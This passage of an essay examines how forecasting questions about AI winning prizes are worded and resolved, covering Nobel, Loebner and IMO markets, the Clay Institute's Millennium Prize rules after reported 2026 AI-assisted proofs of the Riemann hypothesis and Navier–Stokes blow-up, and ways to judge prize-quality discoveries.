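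One trader asked whether a prize for other work would count, such as a literature prize for a book by one of the creators. Another trader answered by quoting the criterion, which already excluded this. The phrase "in any category" was also a good choice, because AlphaFold's Breakthrough Prize was in the life sciences but its Nobel Prize was in chemistry, and a question limited to the Nobel Prize in medicine would have missed it.

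The wording was ambiguous because AlphaFold had far more than two creators. A trader could have insisted that "the creators" meant all of them, who could not have shared the prize under the three-person limit. "At least one of the creators" would have been safer.

A question that names one person is more precise, but the forecast then also depends on how the committee divides the credit. Manifold's *Will Demis Hassabis win a Nobel prize?* stood at 27% before the award. One trader had read the contributions statement in an AlphaFold paper, thought Hassabis's role looked managerial, and doubted that the committee would honour an "institute director".

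The Hassabis market would also resolve as N/A, cancelling all trades, if Hassabis had not won after ten years. Read literally, this rule meant that anyone betting on no could win only if Hassabis died first. The price should therefore have been close to 100%, but it was 27%, so traders probably ignored the rule.

The AlphaFold question was well aligned because it was openly about the people who built an AI system, not about discoveries by AI.

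### "Nobel Prize worth" work

Manifold's *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030* was meant to ask about discoveries directly. Its one-line criterion excluded "some obscure theorem" and narrow technical tasks, and required "Nobel Prize worth work in a legitimate field". In an undated copy, the question is still open, at a probability of 86%.

The traders disagreed about whether AlphaFold had already met this criterion. One argued that the Breakthrough Prize showed the work to be roughly worthy of a Nobel. Another thought the market should perhaps have resolved yes already, and a third asked whether the discovery had to be "bigger than that". One trader proposed resolving yes if AlphaFold won a Nobel, or if the market on whether it would win stayed above 95%. That proposal would have used a prize for building AI to resolve a question about discoveries made by AI.

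The traders argued mostly about AlphaFold's importance, which was easier to judge than whether the AI had done enough of the work. The criterion did not specify how much the AI had to do, so someone could agree that AlphaFold deserved a Nobel but deny that AlphaFold made the discovery. The phrase "obscure theorem" is also unclear, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize and the criterion does not specify whether a famous theorem would count.

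Manifold's *Major physics discovery thanks to AI by the end of 2025?* had a similar problem with the words "thanks to". Its creator commented that the market would resolve yes if an algorithm sifted through 15 terabytes of telescope data a night and found a few odd objects that led physicists to abandon an established theory. A trader then asked about a project that uses machine learning to look for new particles in collider data. In both cases the software would flag something unusual and people would work out what it meant, so the AI's role would be closer to that of IceCube's sensors than to Heron's.

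Amending a criterion in the comments is also unfair to people who have already traded on the original wording.

A question that names a specific prize can still be unclear about what the prize must be awarded for. Manifold's *Will a Nobel prize be awarded for the invention of AGI before 2050?*, which stood at 26%, is about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. One trader objected that inventing AGI does not fit any Nobel category, and that a prize for discoveries made by AGI would be different. The second point is right, but the 2024 physics prize weakens the first, since the Academy treated machine learning as physics. It also leaves room to argue that Hopfield and Hinton have already received the prize for inventing AGI, if AGI turns out to be a neural network.

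A Manifold market, "Will an AI get a Nobel Prize before 2050?", stood at 29%, although Metaculus forecasters' median date for an AI's first Nobel was before 2050. The two groups may have been predicting different events.

### The Loebner Prize

The inventor Hugh Loebner launched the Loebner Prize in 1990 as a contest for chatbots. Judges held typed conversations with a program and a human, and tried to tell which was which. The most convincing program each year won a bronze medal. A silver medal was set aside for the first program that could pass for human in text, but nobody ever won it.

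Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* opened on 24 September 2021. The median forecast from its five forecasters was July 2031. It resolved as ambiguous on 14 March 2025.

Metaculus gives no reason on the question's page, but the likely one is that the prize no longer existed. The organiser, a society for AI research called AISB, lists no contest after September 2019 in its news archive (AISB, 2019). In November 2020, BBC News' *Robot Bores* described the competition as "now defunct". The question opened two years after the last listed contest and ten months after the BBC report. Forecasters still gave about a 10% chance that a silver medal would be awarded before 20 October 2021, less than a month after the question opened.

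The prize had also changed before it ended. In 2019 the organisers dropped the human competitors and let members of the public talk to programs they knew were chatbots, so nobody could have shown that a program was indistinguishable from a human.

"Ambiguous" was a fairer resolution than "never". "Never" would have been defensible, since a defunct contest cannot award medals, but readers might have taken it to mean that chatbots had failed the test, when nobody was running it.

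The Loebner Prize contest has ended, but the standard for its silver medal is still used in forecasting. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a Metaculus question about the first "weakly general" AI requires, among other things, that a system reliably pass an equivalent test. The question can therefore still resolve without the prize, but somebody has to reconstruct the rules. In the older format, four judges each questioned every finalist and a human for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half of the judges to win silver. According to the post, it is unclear how much the judges and the human competitors knew about each other. If a judge could recognise a colleague, a program would find it much harder to win.

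The post also suggests that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. Suppose all four judges can only guess, so each has a 50% chance of mistaking the program for the human. The chance that at least two do so is 11/16, or about 69%, so a perfect program would fail almost a third of the time. A question that requires a system to pass "reliably" would therefore have to specify how many contests it must win.

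### Clauses for a prize that disappears

Some question writers specify what happens if a prize changes or ends. Manifold's *Will anyone win a Nobel Prize for work on biopreservation* covers ways of preserving whole organisms or their brains for possible later revival, including suspended animation. It runs until the end of 2099, and three traders had put the probability at 56%. If the Nobel Prize is renamed, restructured or replaced, the successor counts. If the prize is dissolved, the market resolves as N/A.

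These two clauses can conflict. If the Nobel Foundation closed in 2060 and a university started a "New Nobel Prize" the next year, one trader could point to the dissolution and another to the successor. The market's rules don't specify who decides whether the new prize is a successor. Another Manifold market, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?*, partly solves this problem by accepting an equivalent test if Long Bets, a site for public wagers, no longer exists, and by letting moderators settle ambiguous cases.

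A trader on the suspended animation market wondered whether the Nobel Prize might become obsolete because AI makes most inventions. This matters for a question about AI because the event being forecast could change the prize. If the AI-only prize suggested by the Nobel Turing Challenge's organisers ever replaced a Nobel, a clause that counts successor prizes could make the question resolve yes for an award that nobody had in mind.

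### Waiting for a committee

Even when a prize still exists and the question is clearly worded, the award date depends on the committee. In 2021, the Metaculus user citizen asked when COVID-19 work would win a Nobel Prize. The median forecast was August 2027, but the question resolved almost four years earlier, in October 2023, when Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman won the medicine prize for discoveries that made effective mRNA vaccines possible. Millions of people had already received those vaccines when the question opened, so forecasters were predicting when the committee would act rather than when the science would succeed.

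The wait for a prize also depends on the starting point. Karikó and Weissman published their key paper in 2005, 18 years before their prize, which is close to the usual delay of about 20 years. Counted from the pandemic, their prize came very quickly. The chemistry prize for AlphaFold2 came quickly by either measure, only four years after the system was presented.

When a question has a short deadline, the committee's delay in awarding a prize can decide how it resolves. Manifold's *Will a Nobel Prize in Physics be given for progress*, a market on theories that reconcile quantum mechanics with gravity, had a deadline of 1 January 2026 and stood at 7%. Its creator knew that a prize usually takes a couple of decades, but did "not want a market with too long of a time horizon". The 2025 physics prize went to work on quantum tunnelling, so the answer was no, and it would probably have been no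 even if a brilliant theory of quantum gravity had been published in 2024.

Shorter questions are fine when they are about the prize itself. Manifold's *What will be true about the 2025 Nobel Prize Laureates?* included whether three or more people would share a prize and whether any winner would have a Harvard connection. It resolved on 14 October 2025, within days of the announcements, because the official list contained nearly everything the judge needed.

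### Gold medals without a medal

The answer to a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, can depend on which source is used. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language. According to Willison, Google's Gemini team seems to have taken part officially, but OpenAI did not.

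Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad by the end of 2025?* resolved yes for mathematics. A real-money question on Polymarket, reproduced in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, seemed to be heading toward no. People traded about $1 million on it, and the last trades listed priced "no" at 99.9 cents on the dollar. The question would resolve yes if "any AI" got a gold medal by the end of 2025, but the sources it named for resolution were two separate competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad.

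The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest, so an AI capable of winning gold could still fail the test if its owner kept it private. In 2022 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their forecasts of an AI gold by 2025. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes them. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Yudkowsky then noticed the release requirement and called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle".

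In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?*, one trader reported that real-money markets stood at about 30% while Manifold stood at 70%. Another guessed that this was because the other markets required an open-source AI. Manifold's criterion was a gold-medal score under the human time limits, whoever owned the system, which in effect waived eligibility rules.

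Even when a question specifies a score, its resolution can depend on other details. Traders on the market about Christiano and Yudkowsky's forecasts argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems after the event, as long as it had never seen them. The market depended on either man acknowledging a success, so Christiano was able to end the argument by commenting that only the 2025 contest would count, for a system built beforehand. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022) asked about a similar contest in computing. It apparently accepted a result from outside a live olympiad, since it resolved to 3 February 2025, months before that summer's contest. The community's forecast was 28 November 2025.

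### Five kinds of failure

The problems in these questions fall into five groups, which push the answer in different directions:

| Failure | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear subject | A physics discovery "thanks to AI" | A false yes, when people make the discovery with an AI tool |
| Unclear standard | "Nobel Prize worth" work | A yes or a no, depending on the judge |
| A prize that ends or changes | The Loebner silver medal | Ambiguous, or a false no |
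| Dependence on a committee's timing | Prizes for COVID-19 work and quantum gravity | A date that reflects the committee, or a false no at the deadline |
| A source with narrower rules than the question | The Polymarket olympiad question | A false no |

A question about an AI winning a Nobel Prize can have all five problems at once.

### Questions from 2026

Recent questions about human winners usually specify exactly who must win and which source determines the outcome. Solflare's *2026 Nobel Physics winner?* had a separate market for each candidate and used the Nobel Foundation to verify the outcome. Charles Kane led at 30%, followed by Alexei Kitaev at 21% and Eugene Mele at 19%. Francis Halzen won alone, so all three markets resolved to no. The rules also barred trading by the source's employees and anyone with inside information, which is sensible because the committee deliberates in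 secret.

Accrue's *Nobel Peace Prize winner 2026* covers shared prizes in more detail. If a listed person and a listed organisation win together, the market normally resolves to the person. A fixed order of precedence settles ties among five famous politicians and businessmen, and alphabetical order settles the remaining ties. If there is no announcement by 31 March 2027, the market resolves to "Other". These rules always produce a single answer, but that answer can be misleading. If an AI and a chemist shared a prize, a similar rule could resolve the market to the chemist and hide the AI's win.

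Some delay remains even when a question leaves out the prize. In a forecast of when an AI company will reach a scientific breakthrough, FutureSearch gives a median of February 2030 and allows one or two years for collaborations, verification and peer review. It notes that the papers on two earlier AI systems for science, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, spent 12 to 14 months in review. A discovery made in the year before a deadline could therefore miss it if the criterion requires a published paper.

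## The Riemann hypothesis and the rules of the Millennium Prize

In 2026, AI systems solved two of the problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. By early December, the institute had not decided whom to pay.

The financier Landon Clay founded the institute in 1998 with the mathematician Arthur Jaffe, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). In 2000 he set aside $7 million for solutions to the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had a generally accepted solution before 2026.

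For a forecaster, this prize has an advantage over the Nobel and the Fields Medal because the institute named the problems in advance. Nobody has to judge afterwards whether a discovery was important enough, only whether someone has solved one of the problems and who did.

### The rules in order

The Clay Mathematics Institute adopted its current rules in September 2018, before AI could make a serious attempt at such problems. Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* summarizes the main conditions, and its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) contains the full text.

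The first condition is that a complete solution must be published in a "Qualifying Outlet", normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute with named editors and expert referees. The institute can relax these requirements if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is probably correct. It does not accept direct submissions or consider supplementary material from the author. It is unclear how the rule on supplementary material would apply to a short paper whose full argument is in a computer file.

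At least two years must then pass, during which the solution has to survive "rigorous examination" by mathematicians. They must also generally accept it, and the institute alone decides whether they have. The institute may consider what independent researchers have written about the solution, how often it has been discussed at conferences, and which awards it has won. A Fields Medal or Breakthrough Prize for a proof could therefore help it win a Millennium Prize.

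If the institute thinks the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area. After the committee reports, the institute makes a final decision. It gives the solvers no explanation and keeps its deliberations private for 50 years unless its board and scientific advisers agree to release them.

The rules on credit are unusually flexible. The institute can give the prize to one person or divide it among several solvers "or their heirs". It must pay special attention to whether the solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it may include their author in the award. If it cannot decide who deserves the credit, it may give no prize, even for a correct proof. Letting heirs receive the prize avoids a problem with the Nobel rules, under which the last eligible human partner in an AI-made discovery could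 die while the committee waited.

Under the rules, "any person" may be eligible for the prize money except the institute's current board members and scientific advisers, and anyone who is a "disqualified person" under US tax law. Roughly, that means large donors to the institute, its managers, their families, and companies in which they hold large stakes. The word "person" seems to cover companies, because the final clause requires anyone seeking a prize to submit to certain courts "for itself and its property". Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore probably win. On an ordinary reading of the word, Claude could not, but the institute has sole authority to interpret and change the rules, so it could admit an AI without asking anyone else, which a Nobel committee could not do.

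### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes information about the prime numbers. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, and Li(*x*) is a standard estimate of that number, the hypothesis is true exactly when the error |π(*x*) − Li(*x*)| is never more than a constant times √*x* log *x*. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the error in the estimate to roughly 1.1 million.

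In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published that August, the attempt failed, but an unreleased version of the model improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that lie on the critical line. The improved bound was new mathematics, but it would not have earned any of the prize money because the institute considers only complete solutions.

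The full proof came about three months later. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude late on Sunday 15 November, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Anthropic was about to go public, so he asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about announcing the result. The shares began trading on Thursday, and on Friday Alpöge posted a four-page explanation and released the proof within 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

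Alpöge divided the credit between himself and Claude, but not precisely. He wrote that he had discovered a proof "working with Claude" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). He said he steered the work towards the right framework and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The collaboration produced more than 250,000 pages, but he had not yet written a formal paper. He also admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics.

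So Alpöge seems to have supplied the direction and Claude much of the rest. It is harder to tell who had the idea the proof depended on. The discovery was largely Alpöge's if choosing the framework was the difficult part, but largely Claude's if many people could have suggested the framework and nobody could have finished the argument. Alpöge's motives don't show who deserves the credit, since he works for the company that sells Claude but also has good reason to want credit for proving the Riemann hypothesis. The records of their sessions would be better evidence than a four-page statement.

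### What the institute is waiting for

Hours after the announcement, the institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on its website. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but told the Associated Press that the journey to "a place of real understanding will be long and difficult".

Two weeks later, the Clay Mathematics Institute gave more detail in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December. The update describes the proof as "found and formally verified" and doesn't question its correctness, but says that "the required state of rigorous human understanding" is missing. The institute acknowledges that it wrote the rules when computers and formal verification were less developed, but maintains that their two principles, correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", still hold.

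The 2018 rules require general acceptance of a proof but do not mention human understanding. Until recently the difference hardly mattered, because mathematicians accepted a proof by reading it until they understood it. With Lean, they can accept a proof before they understand it. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that the hypothesis had been solved but that he did not yet understand the proof. Someone who wrote a forecasting question from the text of the rules could have treated the verdict of experts like Kontorovich as acceptance. The institute evidently wants more, and it has the power to interpret its rules that way.

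Bridson also discussed the prize on Numberphile, a YouTube channel about mathematics. IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays the main points. The institute will not pay until mathematicians have extracted enough human-understandable knowledge from the proof. It is still discussing who deserves the credit, and mathematicians are still working out how Alpöge and Claude arrived at the proof. Bridson thinks the money matters less than the credit, because mathematicians are motivated by the beauty of the subject and fair recognition for their work. Alpöge has not said whether he will claim the prize.

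Under the rules, the institute could award the prize to Alpöge, to Anthropic, to Alpöge together with earlier mathematicians whose ideas proved crucial, or to nobody. Awarding it to Claude would require a broad reading of "person", and the institute has given no sign that it plans to read the word that way.

### Navier–Stokes

The other AI solution shows how quickly a dispute over credit can start. The Millennium problem is to determine whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations in three dimensions always stay smooth, or whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite at some point. The institute accepts either answer.

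OpenAI announced a Navier–Stokes blow-up on 8 September 2026. By its own account, which Willison quotes, it heard on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and in response it set AI agents to work on all the open ones. They solved Navier–Stokes on 5 September, after 88 hours, and checking the proof in Lean took another 17. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem. The mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as experts on the subject, according to Daily Baltic, which puts the cost at $10 million or more. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put it at several million dollars in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Both estimates exceed the $1 million prize.

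The agents used a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent several years developing to make such equations blow up. The strategy is to add together an infinite sequence of "layers", each a well-behaved solution, so that the sum contains a singularity. It relies on an external force that acts on the fluid, and the Millennium problem requires this force to be smooth. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's version the combined force was not smooth, and the remaining step was to make it so. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the institute's official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story, according to Quanta Magazine.

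Another team was following the same approach. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof, had used AI models to find a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They published about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had concentrated on this method only after hearing rumours of their work. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, he also claimed that OpenAI had offered him sole authorship of the Navier–Stokes paper but wanted to exclude Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. Scientific American later reported that OpenAI denied the allegations. The company conceded that the pair had reached the Euler result first, but claimed priority for Navier–Stokes.

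OpenAI signed the paper as a company, though the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. OpenAI also said that it did not intend to claim the prize (CNN, 2026), but the institute could still offer it the money. The rules do not require a claim, because the institute expects any plausible solution to be "effectively unmissable".

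It could also recognise the earlier work. On a mathematicians' social network, theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, because their programme led to the success and the institute cannot give the prize to an AI. The rule on earlier insights makes this possible, but it refers to "the inclusion of the author of prior work in the award", which suggests adding them to a list of solvers rather than replacing it. If the institute did honour only the two of them, the money would go to people who joked about not using AI. (Córdoba's line was "I don't use AI: I have Luis.")

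Some mathematicians may also object that the proof exploits a loophole. Most experts leave the external force out of the problem because they assume it makes no difference, and OpenAI's argument may not work without it. But the official description includes the force, and the rules base the prize on that description. For most of the problems, the institute can offer a small consolation prize if a counterexample leaves a reformulated version open, but that clause does not apply to Navier–Stokes. The institute could still judge the answer unsatisfactory, but it would struggle to explain why, especially as Fefferman said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

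The Clay Mathematics Institute has so far been cautious about the Navier-Stokes result too. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem has "apparently been settled" and calls the evaluation process "deliberately unhurried".

### Whether the institute should wait

One argument for waiting, made by De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, is that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and should give them insight. The Fields medallists who criticised AI companies in September made a similar complaint. On this view, a proof that only a computer has checked may establish that the hypothesis is true, but it does not yet give mathematicians the understanding they want. The institute's purposes include deepening "our human understanding of mathematics", so it is entitled to spend its money on that.

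The argument from credit seems stronger, because it does not depend on a disputed definition of proof. The institute has to ask whether a solution rests on somebody else's insight. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the ones before, but someone has to understand the argument to tell which step was the new idea and who thought of it first. In the Navier–Stokes case, the reliance on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa was obvious at once, because the field was small and everyone knew their method. Similar reliance in 250,000 pages could take years to find. A delay only makes the winner wait, but a hasty award to the wrong person would be hard to undo because the institute's decisions are final.

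But Lean has weakened the case for a fixed wait. Two years of examination made sense when a long proof might contain an unnoticed mistake, but a computer that checks every step finds such mistakes much faster. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, which is a far smaller task than checking the proof. A week after the announcement, Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, already treats the hypothesis as proved and compares the proof to the moment when AI overtook people at the board game Go.

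"Human understanding" is also vague. The institute has not specified how many people must understand the proof, or how well. A dozen specialists following the main argument might be enough, or the institute might want a version that graduate students can learn from. People are interested in the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk in Cambridge that nearly overflowed the lecture theatre. But without a standard, the institute could postpone the award indefinitely, and someone who met every condition in the 2018 text could fairly complain that the institute had added another.

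On balance, the institute has good reasons to take its time assigning credit, but weaker reasons to doubt that the problem is solved, and it hardly seems to doubt this itself. The delay is therefore almost irrelevant to a forecast of what AI can do. Even if mathematicians needed until 2035 to understand the proof, AI would still have been able to help find it in 2026.

### Proved, accepted, awarded, collected

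The institute has awarded only one Millennium Prize so far, and the process took a long time even though the proof did not involve AI. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003. Other mathematicians spent years checking it, and in 2006 he was offered a Fields Medal, which he declined. The institute awarded him the million dollars in 2010, and he declined that too. Daily Baltic reports that he objected to the institute's decision to leave out Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own. The institute later used the money to support young mathematicians, according to IT之家.

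Perelman's case separates four events that the word "solved" tends to run together:

| Event | Poincaré conjecture | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 2002–2003 | 5 September 2026, announced on 8 September | 15 November 2026, announced on 20 November |
| Accepted | By 2006 | By some experts within days, but not yet formally by the institute | By some experts within days, but not yet formally by the institute |
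| Awarded | 2010 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Collected | Never | OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize | Alpöge has not said |

A forecasting question has to specify which of these it means. "Will AI solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027?" has already resolved yes if a proof that passes Lean is enough. If the institute must award the prize, the answer is almost certainly no, however capable AI becomes. Unless the institute changed its rules, it could not consider even a paper published tomorrow until December 2028. If a journal published the Riemann proof on 1 June 2027, the two-year wait would end on 1 June 2029, and the institute's committee could begin its work only then. If the process took as long as it did for Perelman, about eight years from proof to prize, the award would come in 2034.

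"Proved" is the closest of the four to a measure of AI's ability, but a question that uses it must specify which date counts. Alpöge had the proof on a Sunday and the public learned of it that Friday, so a question that closed on the Wednesday in between could resolve either way. The simplest solution is to use the date the proof became public, provided it later passes the check. A question that uses "accepted" must name who decides, since mathematicians and the institute may accept a proof years apart.

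"Collected" is the worst wording for a question about AI, because it depends on whether the winner accepts the money. Perelman refused it on principle, and OpenAI can easily afford to do without it. "Awarded" is better, but the institute may award no prize if it never decides who deserves credit for the Riemann proof. The question would then resolve "no" even though everyone accepts the theorem.

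## Judging a discovery to be of prize quality without an award

Unlike solutions to the Millennium problems, most discoveries do not answer a question that an institute has already named as important. If Heron, the AI system in the hypothetical dementia case, finds the cause of the disease in 2030, somebody has to compare the finding with work that has won Nobel Prizes, without waiting for the Nobel committee to decide.

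### What makes work worthy of a Nobel

The Nobel statutes require outstanding importance but give no measure of it. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, told Scientific American that he applies three criteria: the work should be useful, have a large impact and lead scientists to understand more. Heron's finding would do well by these criteria, since a known cause would give drug developers a target and neuroscientists new questions to study.

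But a slightly better battery material also meets all three criteria, and nobody would give it a Nobel Prize. The criteria don't specify how useful the work must be or how much impact it needs. Usefulness is also a better criterion for chemistry than for physics. The 2026 physics prize went to the detection of neutrinos from distant space, which has no obvious practical use, so a judge who required all three criteria might reject prize-winning work.

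The standard for winning a prize can also rise. Omar Yaghi, the 2025 chemistry laureate, told Grove that scientists used to work "in a world of scarcity", where one new material with a magnificent property could open up a large field and win a Nobel Prize. Yaghi expects AI to produce far more such results than people could. If AI systems find 50 remarkable materials in 2031, the committee may honour none of them, even though any one might have won in 1995. If a question is about AI's ability, judges should therefore compare the discovery with past winners rather than that year's rivals, so that the test doesn't get harder as AI improves.

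### If people had to recognise the result

Stefan Hell holds that a discovery includes recognising its importance, which also affects who gets the credit for an AI's result. He told Grove that some people came very close to Nobel-winning discoveries without seeing how important their findings were. On this view, if an AI prints the right answer and a biologist is the first to notice it, the biologist has a better claim to the discovery than the AI.

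Past prizes only partly support Hell's view. Schindler's *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* examined the physics prizes from 1972 to 2024 and found 33 citations for discovering a new kind of thing or a new property of one. Only one of these, the 1987 prize for high-temperature superconductors, honoured a discovery before anyone had correctly explained it. This suggests that somebody usually has to understand a finding before it wins.

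The person who interprets a discovery need not be the one who made it. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson won a share of the 1978 prize for detecting the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, but Robert Dicke, James Peebles and their colleagues explained it in a companion paper. The experimenters who found the first compelling evidence for quarks interpreted it with help from the theorist James Bjorken. They won the prize in 1990 without Bjorken, who never received one. Of the 33 citations, 21 honoured only experimenters, eight only theorists and four both.

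Schindler's evidence does not refute Hell, because it concerns knowing what a thing is, while Hell's point is about knowing that it matters. Still, a committee that honoured Penzias and Wilson could hardly reject an AI's finding just because someone else worked out what it meant.

Hell's objection is stronger when an AI produces a large number of results and people pick out the good one. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, list ten criteria for an AI agent that discovers mathematics by itself. One requires the agent to select a few of its proposals as particularly interesting, and only those count as its discoveries. The agent must also give reasons for its choice, which people or other independent tests should then validate. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) sets a strict requirement at an earlier stage of research.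 To pass its "Nobel-Turing Test", an agent must identify a foundational gap in knowledge by itself, although the test is also open to teams of people and agents.

Yaghi's own work with ChatGPT shows how hard it can be to separate an AI's contribution from that of the scientists using it. His group gave ChatGPT a page and a half on their crystal chemistry. Most of its suggestions were obvious, he said, but a few were things "we would never have thought about". Within three cycles of experiments over two weeks, the group had a more crystalline material than anyone had reported. But the chemists wrote the brief, recognised which suggestions were useful and ran the experiments.

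A judge could decide such cases by looking at how much searching people had to do. If Heron submits a single paper on dementia and doctors need two years to see how important it is, the discovery is still Heron's. If it lists 10 million possible causes in no particular order and a biologist spots the right one, the biologist took the decisive step. For cases in between, the judge would need to know how many candidates the system produced and how it ranked them.

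### Four ways to apply the standard

| Method | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| An award to people whose official citation credits an AI-made discovery | An independent committee applies its own standard | Slow, and citations rarely specify who did what |
| A resolution panel with an eligibility waiver | Can decide within months and inspect the laboratory's records | Depends on who chooses the judges and what biases they share |
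| Pairwise comparison with past winning discoveries | Gives a fixed yardstick and a number | Judges know how much the old discoveries led to |
| A prize open to AI systems | No dispute about eligibility | Has no record to show how high its standard is |

Requiring an award keeps the real committee's judgment, but committees are taking longer to act. Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, calculates that before the 1970s about 90% of Nobel science awards went to papers from the previous 20 years. By 2015 the share was close to half. Physics Today's *The Nobel Prize delay* projects that by the end of the century most potential laureates in physics and chemistry would die before they could win. Committees can still act quickly, and Clancy gives the example of Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who won in 2020, less than a decade after their main discoveries in gene editing.

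The citation is also too short to explain an AI's contribution, so a criterion that relies on it could wrongly give the answer "no". The press releases and background documents that accompany each prize are more informative. Schindler used them to classify discoveries as expected or surprising, and a second reader agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement). Two readers could check in the same way whether the documents credit an AI with the decisive idea. This would work only if the committee chose to mention the AI's contribution.

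Chemistry World's *Honour discoveries, not discoverers* proposes awarding the Nobel Prize to the discovery itself and spending the money on scholarships and fellowships in that line of research. The aim is fairness to overlooked collaborators, but an AI-made discovery could also win under the ordinary rules, because the discoverer's identity would no longer matter. The article's proposal to give the public a say in the choice, however, would make the prize a weaker guide to expert opinion.

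No established prize of comparable standing seems to invite AI systems to compete. The organisers of the Nobel Turing Challenge have suggested one, but in October 2025 Scientific American reported that they were still discussing how to fund it. An annual prize for AI alone might also go to the best entry even if that entry was poor, as the Loebner Prize's bronze medal did. Such a prize would measure Nobel quality only if the judges could withhold it in a weak year.

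Nominations cannot provide an earlier sign of merit than awards, because the Nobel nomination files stay closed for at least 50 years. Even a public nomination would show only that one qualified person thought the work worth proposing.

### The 2018 survey of prizewinning discoveries

In 2018 the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the scientist Michael Nielsen set out to compare discoveries made decades apart, to find out whether science was slowing down. They asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields. A physicist might have to decide whether the discovery of the neutron or of the cosmic microwave background contributed more to scientific understanding.

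Nanopolitan (2018) quotes Collison and Nielsen's article in The Atlantic. For the physics prize, 93 physicists from the world's top academic departments judged 1,370 pairs of discoveries, or about 15 each. Collison and Nielsen dated each discovery by when it was made rather than when it won the prize. They then scored each decade by the chance that a random discovery from it would beat one from another decade.

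In physics, discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s scored highest. UnHerd points out another good period in the 1960s, followed by an apparent decline. The physics scores stop at the end of the 1980s because, according to the extracts in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), only three discoveries made since 1990 had won the Nobel Prize by then, too few for a good estimate. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century scored higher than those from the first, but Clancy sees no obvious trend within the second half.

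Clancy warns that any such rating reflects a field's biases and blind spots about itself, and that the Nobel may be too idiosyncratic to reveal much about science in general. The bias remains a problem for a prize-quality question, but the idiosyncrasy matters less because the question is about the Nobel standard itself. Raters would also have less hindsight for a finding from 2030, with only two or three years to see what followed from it, than physicists have had for the neutron, discovered most of a century ago. The sample question also covers only one of Nordén's criteria, scientific understanding, so a cure that worked for unknown reasons might do badly.

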